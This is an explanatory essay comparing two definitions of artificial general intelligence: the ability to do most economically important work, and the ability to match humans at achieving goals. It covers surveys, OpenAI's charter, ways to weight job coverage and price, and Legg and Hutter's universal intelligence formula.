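# Two ways to define artificial general intelligence: doing most economically important work, or matching the human ability to achieve goals in the world

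## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as general and as capable as a human being. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, and forecasters predict when it will arrive, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days before, OpenAI's chief executive had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, as George Musser (2026) observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

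Forecasters mostly use one of two definitions. Under the *labour-centred definition*, a system is AGI when it can do most economically important work at least as well as human workers. Under the *goal-centred definition*, a system is AGI when it matches humans at achieving goals across many real situations. A system that could do everything would meet both definitions, but one that is strong in some areas and weak in others may meet only one.

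Imagine a system that does most office jobs as well as a trained employee, for less than the employee's wage. It keeps accounts, drafts contracts, answers customers and writes software. Its owners then give it a small shop to run. It orders stock and files the taxes on time, but it misses the signs that a supplier is cheating and sticks to a plan that stopped working in the second month. The shop closes within a year. The owners also give it a seat on a planning committee at head office. It writes the committee's best briefing papers but loses every important vote, because it cannot tell which members are wavering or what would persuade them.

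Two people could agree about everything this system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. It is AGI, or very nearly, under the labour-centred definition. It fails at shopkeeping, which is paid work, but the definition requires only most economically important work, and hardly anyone is paid just to win arguments in committee. It is not AGI under the goal-centred definition, because running a shop and persuading a meeting are ordinary examples of pursuing an aim over time among people who have aims of their own, and plenty of humans manage both.

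Whether a system meets the labour-centred definition depends on what counts as work. If nursing, roofing and cooking count, a system that does only office jobs might cover less than half of all work. The one-sentence definitions leave several such questions open, and anyone who applies the definitions has to answer them, knowingly or not.

### The choices inside a definition

A definition of AGI has to specify which humans set the standard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a "well-educated adult" and stress that they do not mean the combined skills of all such adults. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced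 the "Levels of AGI", compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets the standard at expert level and includes projects that last months.

Suppose a system drafts contracts better than 95% of all adults. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so the system could still be worse than nearly every lawyer. An employer deciding whether to use the system will compare it with a lawyer, so the labour-centred definition favours trained workers as the standard. Many goals outside work have no profession devoted to them, and for those the average adult is a more natural standard. The humans in the comparison also need the right equipment. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no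 modern safety aids would not be very informative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them.

A definition also has to settle how to count tasks and how many of them a system must be able to do. "Most work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. In a firm with eight clerks on $40,000 a year and two engineers on $200,000, a system that can do only the clerks' work covers 80% of the jobs but 44% of the wage bill ($320,000 of $720,000). Its task coverage, meaning the weighted share of work it can do at the required quality and price, therefore depends on which weights the forecaster picks. Morris and colleagues leave open what proportion of tasks a system must pass. They expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

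Economic value is an attractive way to pick the tasks because wages and prices already measure it. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, though they concede that some of it shows up indirectly, in book sales or in the success of a chief executive. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues more broadly that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so every definition of AGI carries a judgement about which abilities are worth having. It reads OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, as assuming that other kinds of work are less valuable. That inference seems too quick, since a company can use wages as a measure without believing that unpaid work is worth less. But the point about judgement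 holds for both definitions, because somebody also has to choose the goals in the goal-centred one.

A test that reports only whether an answer was right leaves out its price. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes how, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did far better than earlier models on a set of abstract visual puzzles, at about $30 a puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The result demonstrates ability at either price, but both are too high for o3 to replace a person who finds the puzzles easy. The labour-centred definition therefore needs a price limit. The goal-centred definition can mostly do without one, although a system does poorly at running a shop if it costs more than the shop takes in. Speed raises the same issue. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a coding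 bug in one minute is likely to be much more useful than one that needs six hours.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out because they think physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, and they note that robots seem to lag behind software. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind rather than limbs or sensors. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that ranking the mental above the physical is itself a value judgement, and that physical tasks look no harder to test. The "coffee test", which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, supports their point about testing: a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, and anyone can see whether it succeeded. Leaving out physical work narrows the labour-centred definition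 from "most work" to "most desk work", though METR at least states the limit by writing "non-physical work" into its definition. The goal-centred definition is less affected because many physical goals can be achieved through other people, as when a shopkeeper with a telephone and a bank account hires somebody to carry boxes.

A company could perhaps cover most jobs with a thousand narrow programs, none of which could do another's work. That might be fine financially, but a shop needs something that can handle problems no specialist program was built for. Musser explains that generality and skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with those early models. Morris and colleagues disagree,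 arguing that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough across its range.

A definition of AGI also has to settle where one system ends, which is unclear. A modern AI product is a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, since outsiders often cannot separate them. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (Live Science, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on one puzzle benchmark with a proprietary harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one.

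A definition also has to settle whether it measures feasibility, meaning whether AI could do a job, or adoption, meaning whether employers actually use it. Morris and colleagues want definitions to rest on feasibility alone. Laws that require a human signature, or customers who insist on dealing with a person, can prevent adoption without changing what the system can do. METR lists some definitions that depend on adoption instead, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. A system that could do every job would not meet them if governments banned it, and a firm could conceivably earn $100 billion from a quite narrow system.

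Adoption is still useful evidence of what a system can do. Systems often perform worse in ordinary use than under ideal conditions. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate the image generator DALL-E 2 at expert level in theory but perhaps only at competent level in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produce its best work. If a supposedly capable system has no customers, that is a reason to check again whether it can do the job, but not to withhold the name AGI if it can.

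### Where the term came from

Something like both definitions appeared early on. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying a plane and planning a battle. Morris and colleagues fault this definition for emphasising brain-like processes, although Gubrud added straight away that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. His test is whether they can replace human brains in these tasks, which is close to the labour-centred definition but explicitly includes military work.

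The term spread through people who did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin "in 2002 or so" about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and his former employee Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers used it in a separate sense concerning whether a machine really has a mind. The book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and learn to handle kinds its makers never told it about. This description leans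 towards the goal-centred definition. The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that Legg and Marcus Hutter later characterised intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Scientific American, 2024). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considers the term pejorative because it implied that everyone working on those narrower problems was wasting their time.

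The range of tasks has shrunk since then. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke, have a fight and play office politics. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to most of the "economically valuable" part of that computer work. According to the jasmi.news essay, definitions have drifted towards whatever is measurable and achievable. A more charitable reading is that software able to do most desk work would matter enormously even if it couldn't grease a car. But the narrower definitions also tend to leave out office politics, which requires no physical skill,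 so the imagined office system can qualify as AGI even if it loses every vote.

### Cognitive tests

A third kind of definition is based on the abilities of the human mind. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed an influential early version, a scale that grades systems by how well they perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance on most tasks | General systems placed there in 2023 |
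|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Human-run services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | None |

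Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's labour threshold to the Exceptional level and Legg's formulation to the Competent level, two levels lower. The higher placement makes sense if "outperform humans" means beating nearly every skilled worker. A labour-centred definition that requires only matching the typical worker would also sit at Competent. Morris and colleagues did not provide a test for the levels, and they left open which tasks one should include.

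Hendrycks and colleagues filled that gap in October 2025. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test results, and took ten abilities from it: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights make scores below 100% hard to interpret. A system that never retained anything new could still score 90%, but as an employee it would remember nothing it had learned on earlier days.

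These tests measure faculties, whereas the labour-centred and goal-centred definitions concern what a system gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation. A faculty score also may not mean the same for a machine as for a person, since, as Mitchell warns, a machine that does well on a human exam may be unable to do what a person with the same mark could do.

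Burnell and colleagues come closer to describing the imagined shopkeeper's failures, because their own list of ten faculties includes social cognition and the executive functions that govern planning. They replace the single total with a profile that shows where a system falls within the human range on each faculty. Such a profile might well explain why the shop closed, but predicting the closure is harder. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks, and that anyone about to deploy a system should also test it on the actual work.

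## The case for defining AGI by economically important work

People who define AGI by economically important work start with jobs rather than mental faculties. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in 2005 that because humans do many different jobs, a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do them too. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his reply at length.

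Work is also where most people will feel the effects of AI. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labour market at more than $9.4 trillion. If AI can do a large part of that work, it will affect household incomes, company profits and tax revenues, whatever psychologists conclude about its mind. A government that asks when AGI will arrive probably cares more about these effects than about how AI scores on memory tests.

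This definition allows tasks to be ranked by wages. Anyone who designs a test of general intelligence has to decide how much a chess problem should count next to a tax return, and the answer depends largely on the designer's taste. Employers already make such decisions when they pay more for some work than for other work. Their decisions are not impartial, because people with more money have more say, but millions of separate buyers make them, and each loses money by paying for something useless.

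Jobs also come with standards of success. An accountant's books have to balance, for example, and a roof has to keep the rain out. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, proposed testing machines against such standards. Researchers would list the economically important jobs, set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for commercial drivers, and count how many a machine passes.

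A test that covers many jobs is harder to pass with a trick than a test of any single task. MIRI recalls that leading researchers once thought a machine that played top-level chess would be close to general intelligence, but the machines that later beat the best players could do little else. Google's early self-driving cars would also have looked like AGI to someone in the 1960s, but they relied on very precise road maps that Google had made beforehand. A shortcut may exist for chess or driving, but the same shortcut is unlikely to work for the jobs of paralegals, roofers and hotel managers.

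### The main versions

Nilsson called the proposal the "employment test". *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, illustrates it with 22 jobs from an American list of more than 1,500. These include dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor, so physical work counts. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, with no pass mark.

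No human could pass such a test, since nobody can do most of the jobs on a list of 1,500. Some critics conclude that the test detects superintelligence rather than human-level intelligence. MIRI concedes that the comparison is a bit unfair, but answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. A machine that learns quickly, never sleeps and forgets almost nothing would effectively have those lifetimes. This reply works for a single system that can learn new jobs, but not for a large collection of specialised programs. Nilsson did want general-purpose, "educable" systems, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of published definitions.

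In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) lowered the standard from all jobs to most of them. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, mostly AI researchers and philosophers, and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would associate the survey with one camp. One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. The objection has some merit, because the phrase could mean either a typical member of the profession or a typical person, and the second is a much lower standard for a job like surgery, which most people have never been trained to do.

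Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but made the standard much stricter. In their survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group about occupations instead of tasks, defining "full automation of labor" as the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

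*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey's later edition, which asked the same pair of questions. The full instructions told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member", and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The survey's designers regard the two wordings as nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet respondents expected full automation decades later than HLMI.

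The best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It requires more skill than Müller and Bostrom's wording ("outperform" rather than "at least as well"), but still for only "most" of the work. The words "highly autonomous" exclude a tool that needs a skilled worker to operate it. The plural "systems" seems to allow a collection of programs. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a review of AGI definitions, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that the charter does not specify where one occupation ends and another begins, or what quality, supervision, cost and time to assume.

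The charter also does not specify whether the work includes physical jobs. Morris and colleagues infer that the work excludes them, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence for the meaning of a sentence written three years earlier, and a literal reading would include economically valuable physical jobs such as plumbing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since used looser language. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* records his 2025 description of AGI as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", which mentions neither work nor value. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

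In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, included a dollar figure in its version of the idea. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its forecasts about AI. In the announcement, Nick Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world where, for any human who can do any job, some computer program can do it for "$25/hr or less". Different programs could do different jobs, and whole companies could consist of AI managers and AI workers.

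Beckstead used the $25 figure only to describe the size of the change, though people often quote it as the Future Fund's threshold for AGI. Under the announcement's definition, AGI has been developed when AI systems power a "comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". This definition starts from labour, but whether AI qualifies depends on how much the world changes. AI that could not do every job, for instance because some people want emotional support from a human, could still qualify. So could AI that caused human extinction, even though this would not appear as economic growth.

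The fund's parent company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt within months, and the prizes probably went unpaid. Open Philanthropy, another funder, then ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes and revised the definition. The new version required AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". This wording includes jobs that a system can't do yet but could soon learn, just as an employer might hire a trainee. The word "strategically" adds tasks that matter for power or security, even if the people who do them earn little.

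Some forecasters now use a threshold for AGI that Aguilera Briones describes as the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers automate them.

### Measuring how much work AI can do

All these versions rely on some measure of task coverage. The calculation gives each job a weight, adds up the weights of the jobs that AI can do, and ignores the rest:

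**coverage = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ**

Here *w* is a job's share of all work, so the weights add up to 1. The value of *a* is 1 if AI does the job well enough and cheaply enough, and 0 otherwise. To use the formula, a forecaster has to choose a list of jobs, a way to weight them, a standard of quality, a price limit and a minimum total. "Most" suggests a total of more than 0.5, while HLMI requires 1.

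In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical jobs at $30,000 a year, 39 do office jobs at $80,000, and one is a scientist who earns $100,000. AI can do all the office jobs, better and more cheaply than the people who hold them, but none of the other jobs.

| Group | Workers | Total wages | Share of workers | Share of wages | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical jobs | 60 | $1,800,000 | 60% | 36% | No |
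| Office jobs | 39 | $3,120,000 | 39% | 62% | Yes |
| Science | 1 | $100,000 | 1% | 2% | No |

AI can do most of the work if dollars count equally, and well under half of it if people do.

Counting professions could give yet another answer. If the 60 physical workers were all farmhands and the 39 office workers held 39 different posts, AI could do 39 of the 41 professions. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged in their survey that it might have been better to specify whether they meant most professions or "the professions most working people do".

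The words "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter suggest weighting work by wages. A forecaster worried about unemployment has good reason to count workers instead, because automating a dishwasher's job puts as many people out of work as automating a banker's. Counting professions is harder to justify, since the result changes whenever a statistician splits one job title into two.

The main versions give different verdicts on the office AI:

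| Version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | A score of 39%, if each worker's job counts once |
| Müller and Bostrom | Not reached if "most" refers to workers; possibly reached if it refers to professions |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | Not reached |
| OpenAI's charter | Reached by wages, not by workers |
| Future Fund | Reached only if the effects are as profound as those of replacing all labour cheaply |
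| 90% of economic roles | Not reached |

Real economies show a similar but smaller gap between the weightings. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every American occupation by whether people can do it entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs qualify and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. An AI that could replace all of those workers and nobody else would therefore have covered less than half of American work in 2020, whether measured by jobs or by wages. It might still have been able to do most tasks, because many of the remaining jobs include some paperwork.

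In 2025, Chopra and colleagues matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 923 American occupations require, and weighted those skills by wages. They estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of wages, or about $1.2 trillion, and about 16% of the labour tasks in official classifications. Weighting by wages can therefore give a lower figure than counting tasks.

Unlike the formula above, their method gives a job partial credit when AI can do some of it. It is also generous in counting a skill once AI has demonstrated it in at least one context, though it leaves out robots. Chopra and colleagues describe the result as exposure to AI and warn against reading it as a forecast of lost jobs. It measures the tools of 2025, and newer models can do considerably more.

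### Why price belongs in the definition

A machine that can do a job may cost far more than the person who does it now. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) therefore separates human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and treats the second as more relevant to whether people lose their jobs.

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to students at Stanford, Buck Shlegeris (2020) illustrated the difference with a machine that can do all the intellectual work a human can. Shlegeris asked how the world would change at various prices for an hour's worth of human work. The machine is equally intelligent at every price, but its effects differ. At $500,000 an hour the world would hardly change, because nobody would pay that much for average intelligence. Somebody earning that rate would make about a billion dollars in a year of 2,000 working hours. At $100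 an hour, roughly what a well-trained professional in a rich country costs, "life gets pretty interesting", and at $10 an hour Shlegeris expected "really, really wild" effects.

The 100-worker economy illustrates the same argument with numbers. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, the physical workers earn $15 an hour, the office workers $40 and the scientist $50. Suppose AI, with robots where necessary, can do all 100 jobs as well as the people who hold them, but a job counts only if AI costs less than the worker's wage.

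| Price of AI per hour | Coverage by workers | Coverage by wages |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $100 | 0% | 0% |
| $25 | 40% | 64% |
| $10 | 100% | 100% |

This AI would meet the Future Fund's description because it could do any job for $25 an hour. It would not meet the definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, because 60 of the 100 people would cost less. A fixed price in dollars is easy to check, but it is too generous for badly paid work and too strict for well-paid work. An AI surgeon that cost $60 an hour would fail the test, even though it would be much cheaper than a human surgeon. Inflation also makes a fixed price stricter each year unless somebody adjusts it.

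The delay between AI that can do the work at any cost and AI that can do it at human cost may be short, because prices can fall quickly. Shlegeris suggested imagining a machine that costs $10,000 an hour at first and half as much every 18 months. It would reach $100 after about ten years and $10 after about fifteen. Shlegeris guessed that the real fall would be faster, perhaps tenfold a year for a couple of years, which would bring the price from $10,000 to $100 in two. If progress is that fast, leaving out price will change a forecast by only a few years.

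If the definition includes a price, a system could become AGI overnight because electricity got cheaper, with no change to the system itself. That will seem absurd to someone who wants to know how intelligent a machine is. But predicting what will happen to office workers requires knowing the price, and the labour-centred definition is mainly for people with questions like that.

A stronger objection is that a few hours of very expensive thought could still matter enormously, for example if they produced a new drug. Shlegeris accepted that some users would pay a lot, since some financial traders already earn thousands of dollars an hour and a faster machine might be worth even more. The sensible limit on the machine's cost is therefore what it would cost to have people do the same job. If no human could do the job, there is no wage to compare, and the job doesn't count under the labour-centred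 definition.

A definition of AGI can set a price limit without requiring employers to buy the system. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), a paper in Marxian economics, distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI can in principle do from the share that firms actually hand over to it, after allowing for cost, profit and the difficulty of changing how they work. The share that AI can do within a price limit falls between the two, because it excludes work that AI can do only at a loss but includes work that AI could do profitably if managers, unions or regulators agreed.

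### Which year's work?

The mix of jobs changes over time, partly because machines take over some of them. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and farming was still a huge employer in much of the world in 1900. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines have since taken over a large part of the work people did then. Together with the machinery of other trades, they could come close to doing "most economically valuable work" as measured by the jobs of 1900, but nobody thinks these machines are AGI.

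The charter's wording avoids part of this objection, because a tractor needs a driver and so is not highly autonomous. It lets one farmer do the work of many, but it cannot do the farmer's job, so that job would still score 0 in the coverage formula even though most farmhands have gone. But requiring autonomy does not remove the problem. Self-driving tractors and robotic milkers could in principle do almost everything a farm labourer did in 1900 and would still be no use in an office.

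Forecasters can keep the definition from shifting as the economy changes by fixing the list of jobs and their weights at a particular date. Forum writers disagree about which date to use, and one prefers to weigh the work after the economy has adjusted to AI. On this view, AI does most economically valuable work when it earns more than half of all income and human labour earns much less than half. This test correctly excludes farm machinery, which accounts for only a small part of a modern economy.

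Another writer answers with a thought experiment in which a technology's success shrinks its share of the economy. Somebody in 1800 wants to know how important mechanised farming will be, so they telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy it makes up. The share is tiny, and so is the share for top hats, so the caller concludes that neither will matter much. Mechanised farming's share is tiny only because food became cheap and people moved on to other work.

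The same thing could happen to AI. Suppose the price of office work in the 100-worker economy falls by 95%, while the amount of it and all other wages stay the same. The office work then costs $156,000 instead of $3,120,000, out of a new total of $2,056,000. AI's share of the work is 62% at the old wages but about 8% at the new prices, although it does the same jobs. The real fall would probably be smaller, since people buy more of what gets cheaper. Still, a forecaster who weighted jobs by the new prices could miss one of the largest changes in economic history.

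Defenders of the later date reply by imagining a world where AI does all the office work for almost nothing and people earn their living with their hands. Those people would see that machines cannot do most of what humans do all day, and would deny that AGI had arrived. The earlier date also allows AGI to arrive by ordinary progress. If programmers spent 50 years writing ordinary software that gradually took over half of today's tasks, their programs would together pass the threshold without anybody noticing a new kind of machine.

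Economists who measure inflation have a similar choice between the goods people used to buy and the goods they buy now, and they often calculate it both ways. For AGI, the earlier date seems better for most forecasts, because people who ask about AI's effect on work usually mean the work that exists now. The 90% threshold with 2025 as its base year follows this approach, and its high percentage makes it harder for automation in one large industry to count as AGI. By 2045, however, a fixed list will include jobs that nobody does and omit some that many people do, so a forecast that runs for decades should probably also report coverage of the jobs that exist at the time.

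The definition also has to use wages from the base year. If AI drives the pay of office workers down from $40 an hour to $5, an AI that costs $10 an hour is no longer "cheaper than human workers", and its coverage falls because AI has lowered wages. Comparing its price with wages from before it arrived, adjusted for inflation, avoids this problem.

### Abilities without a price and systems without users

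Morris and colleagues object that creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They would rather choose tasks that people value in a broad sense, which includes social and artistic value as well as money.

Part of this objection does not apply to the coverage formula, because it scores whole jobs rather than separate skills. Nilsson's 22 examples include home health aide and marriage and family counsellor. An AI that cannot tell when a client is close to tears does not do a counsellor's job well, so it gets no credit for the job, even if it takes good notes. The formula does not need a separate price for empathy, because the counsellor's fee already covers everything the job requires.

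The answer is weaker for abilities that people mostly use outside work, such as raising their own children or consoling friends. Economists sometimes value unpaid care at what it would cost to hire somebody, but a nanny doesn't fully replace a parent who is away for a month. Paid care raises a related problem, because if jobs are weighted by wages and carers earn little, AI could fail at every caring job and still do most economically important work.

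A defender of the labour-centred definition can accept this, because the definition does not have to be a theory of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes, calls the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because skill at particular tasks is a poor guide to how well a system learns new ones. An AI that had learned every existing job by brute force would transform the economy even if it learned slowly, and someone forecasting wages would be right to care more about that transformation than about the AI's learning speed.

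Morris and colleagues also object that a capable system produces no economic value while it is not in use. Nilsson had dealt with this in 2005. According to MIRI, he first required programs to perform people's jobs, then changed the requirement to being able to automate them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did, so machines might never do them. AI Impacts likewise tells its survey respondents to consider feasibility.

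The objection therefore applies only to definitions that require AI to have replaced workers. Morris and colleagues accept that it does not apply to definitions that require AI to be able to replace them. The charter's word "outperform" could mean either, but it can naturally be read as a claim about ability.

Relying on ability makes the definition harder to check. Aguilera Briones notes that it is difficult to establish whether AI can do a job without deploying it, since office work involves demands that exams don't include. Employment figures would not settle the matter either, because everyone could still have work even if AI did every job better. Foresight Institute points to the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour AI can either prepare ten sets of accounts or cook two meals, while a person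 can prepare one set or cook one meal. The AI gives up five sets of accounts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing power is scarce, it therefore makes sense for the AI to prepare accounts and the person to cook, although the person's wages might not cover the rent.

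## The case for defining AGI by the ability to achieve goals

People who define AGI by the ability to achieve goals think humans became dominant because they could get what they wanted in situations that nothing in their past had prepared them for. Humans moved into the Arctic by making coats from animal fur, crossed open sea in boats, and settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone earned a wage. Paid work is one product of the same ability. For example, people worked out how to build roofs to stay dry, and eventually others paid them to build roofs too.

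On this view, a list of jobs is a record of problems that humans have already solved. A machine could learn every job on the list and still lack the human ability to solve new ones. For example, the office system failed as a shopkeeper because no manual covered how to deal with its dishonest supplier.

The goal-centred definition also doesn't depend on which year's jobs are counted. Farm machinery can't handle unfamiliar problems, so it wouldn't qualify as AGI under this definition.

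The AI pioneer John McCarthy described intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude advantages such as strong arms or a large inheritance, but critics reply that the definition still measures power in practice.

### From a sentence to a formula

McCarthy's description is one of dozens that Legg and Hutter (2007) collected from psychologists and AI researchers in *Universal Intelligence*. Many of the definitions describe an individual who pursues an aim in an environment and meets situations that nobody could fully foresee. Legg and Hutter condensed them into a single sentence, which defines intelligence by how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

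Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention memory, reasoning or any other faculty. They treat intelligence as the effect of such faculties, so a machine could be intelligent because of abilities that no human has. The machine would get no credit for them on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built from ten human abilities.

To express their definition mathematically, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. On each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards to represent the goal because some agents can't understand a goal stated in words, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

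In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, both will land heads 81% of the time. An intelligent agent will notice this after a while and start guessing two.

Which agent earns more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn. Another spends 80 turns exploring, earns only 0.2 on each of them, and then earns 1.0 on every turn after that. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a deadline, so they include only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. How much an early success counts compared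 with a late one then depends on the environment.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much each environment counts. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

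The resulting score is called universal intelligence:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment, with a goal built into its rewards |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
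| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

This formula has the same structure as the one for task coverage, but its weights depend on simplicity instead of shares of work, and an agent gets partial credit for achieving part of a goal.

### Why nobody can compute the score

K measures how short a description can be made. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, so that string's complexity is low. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

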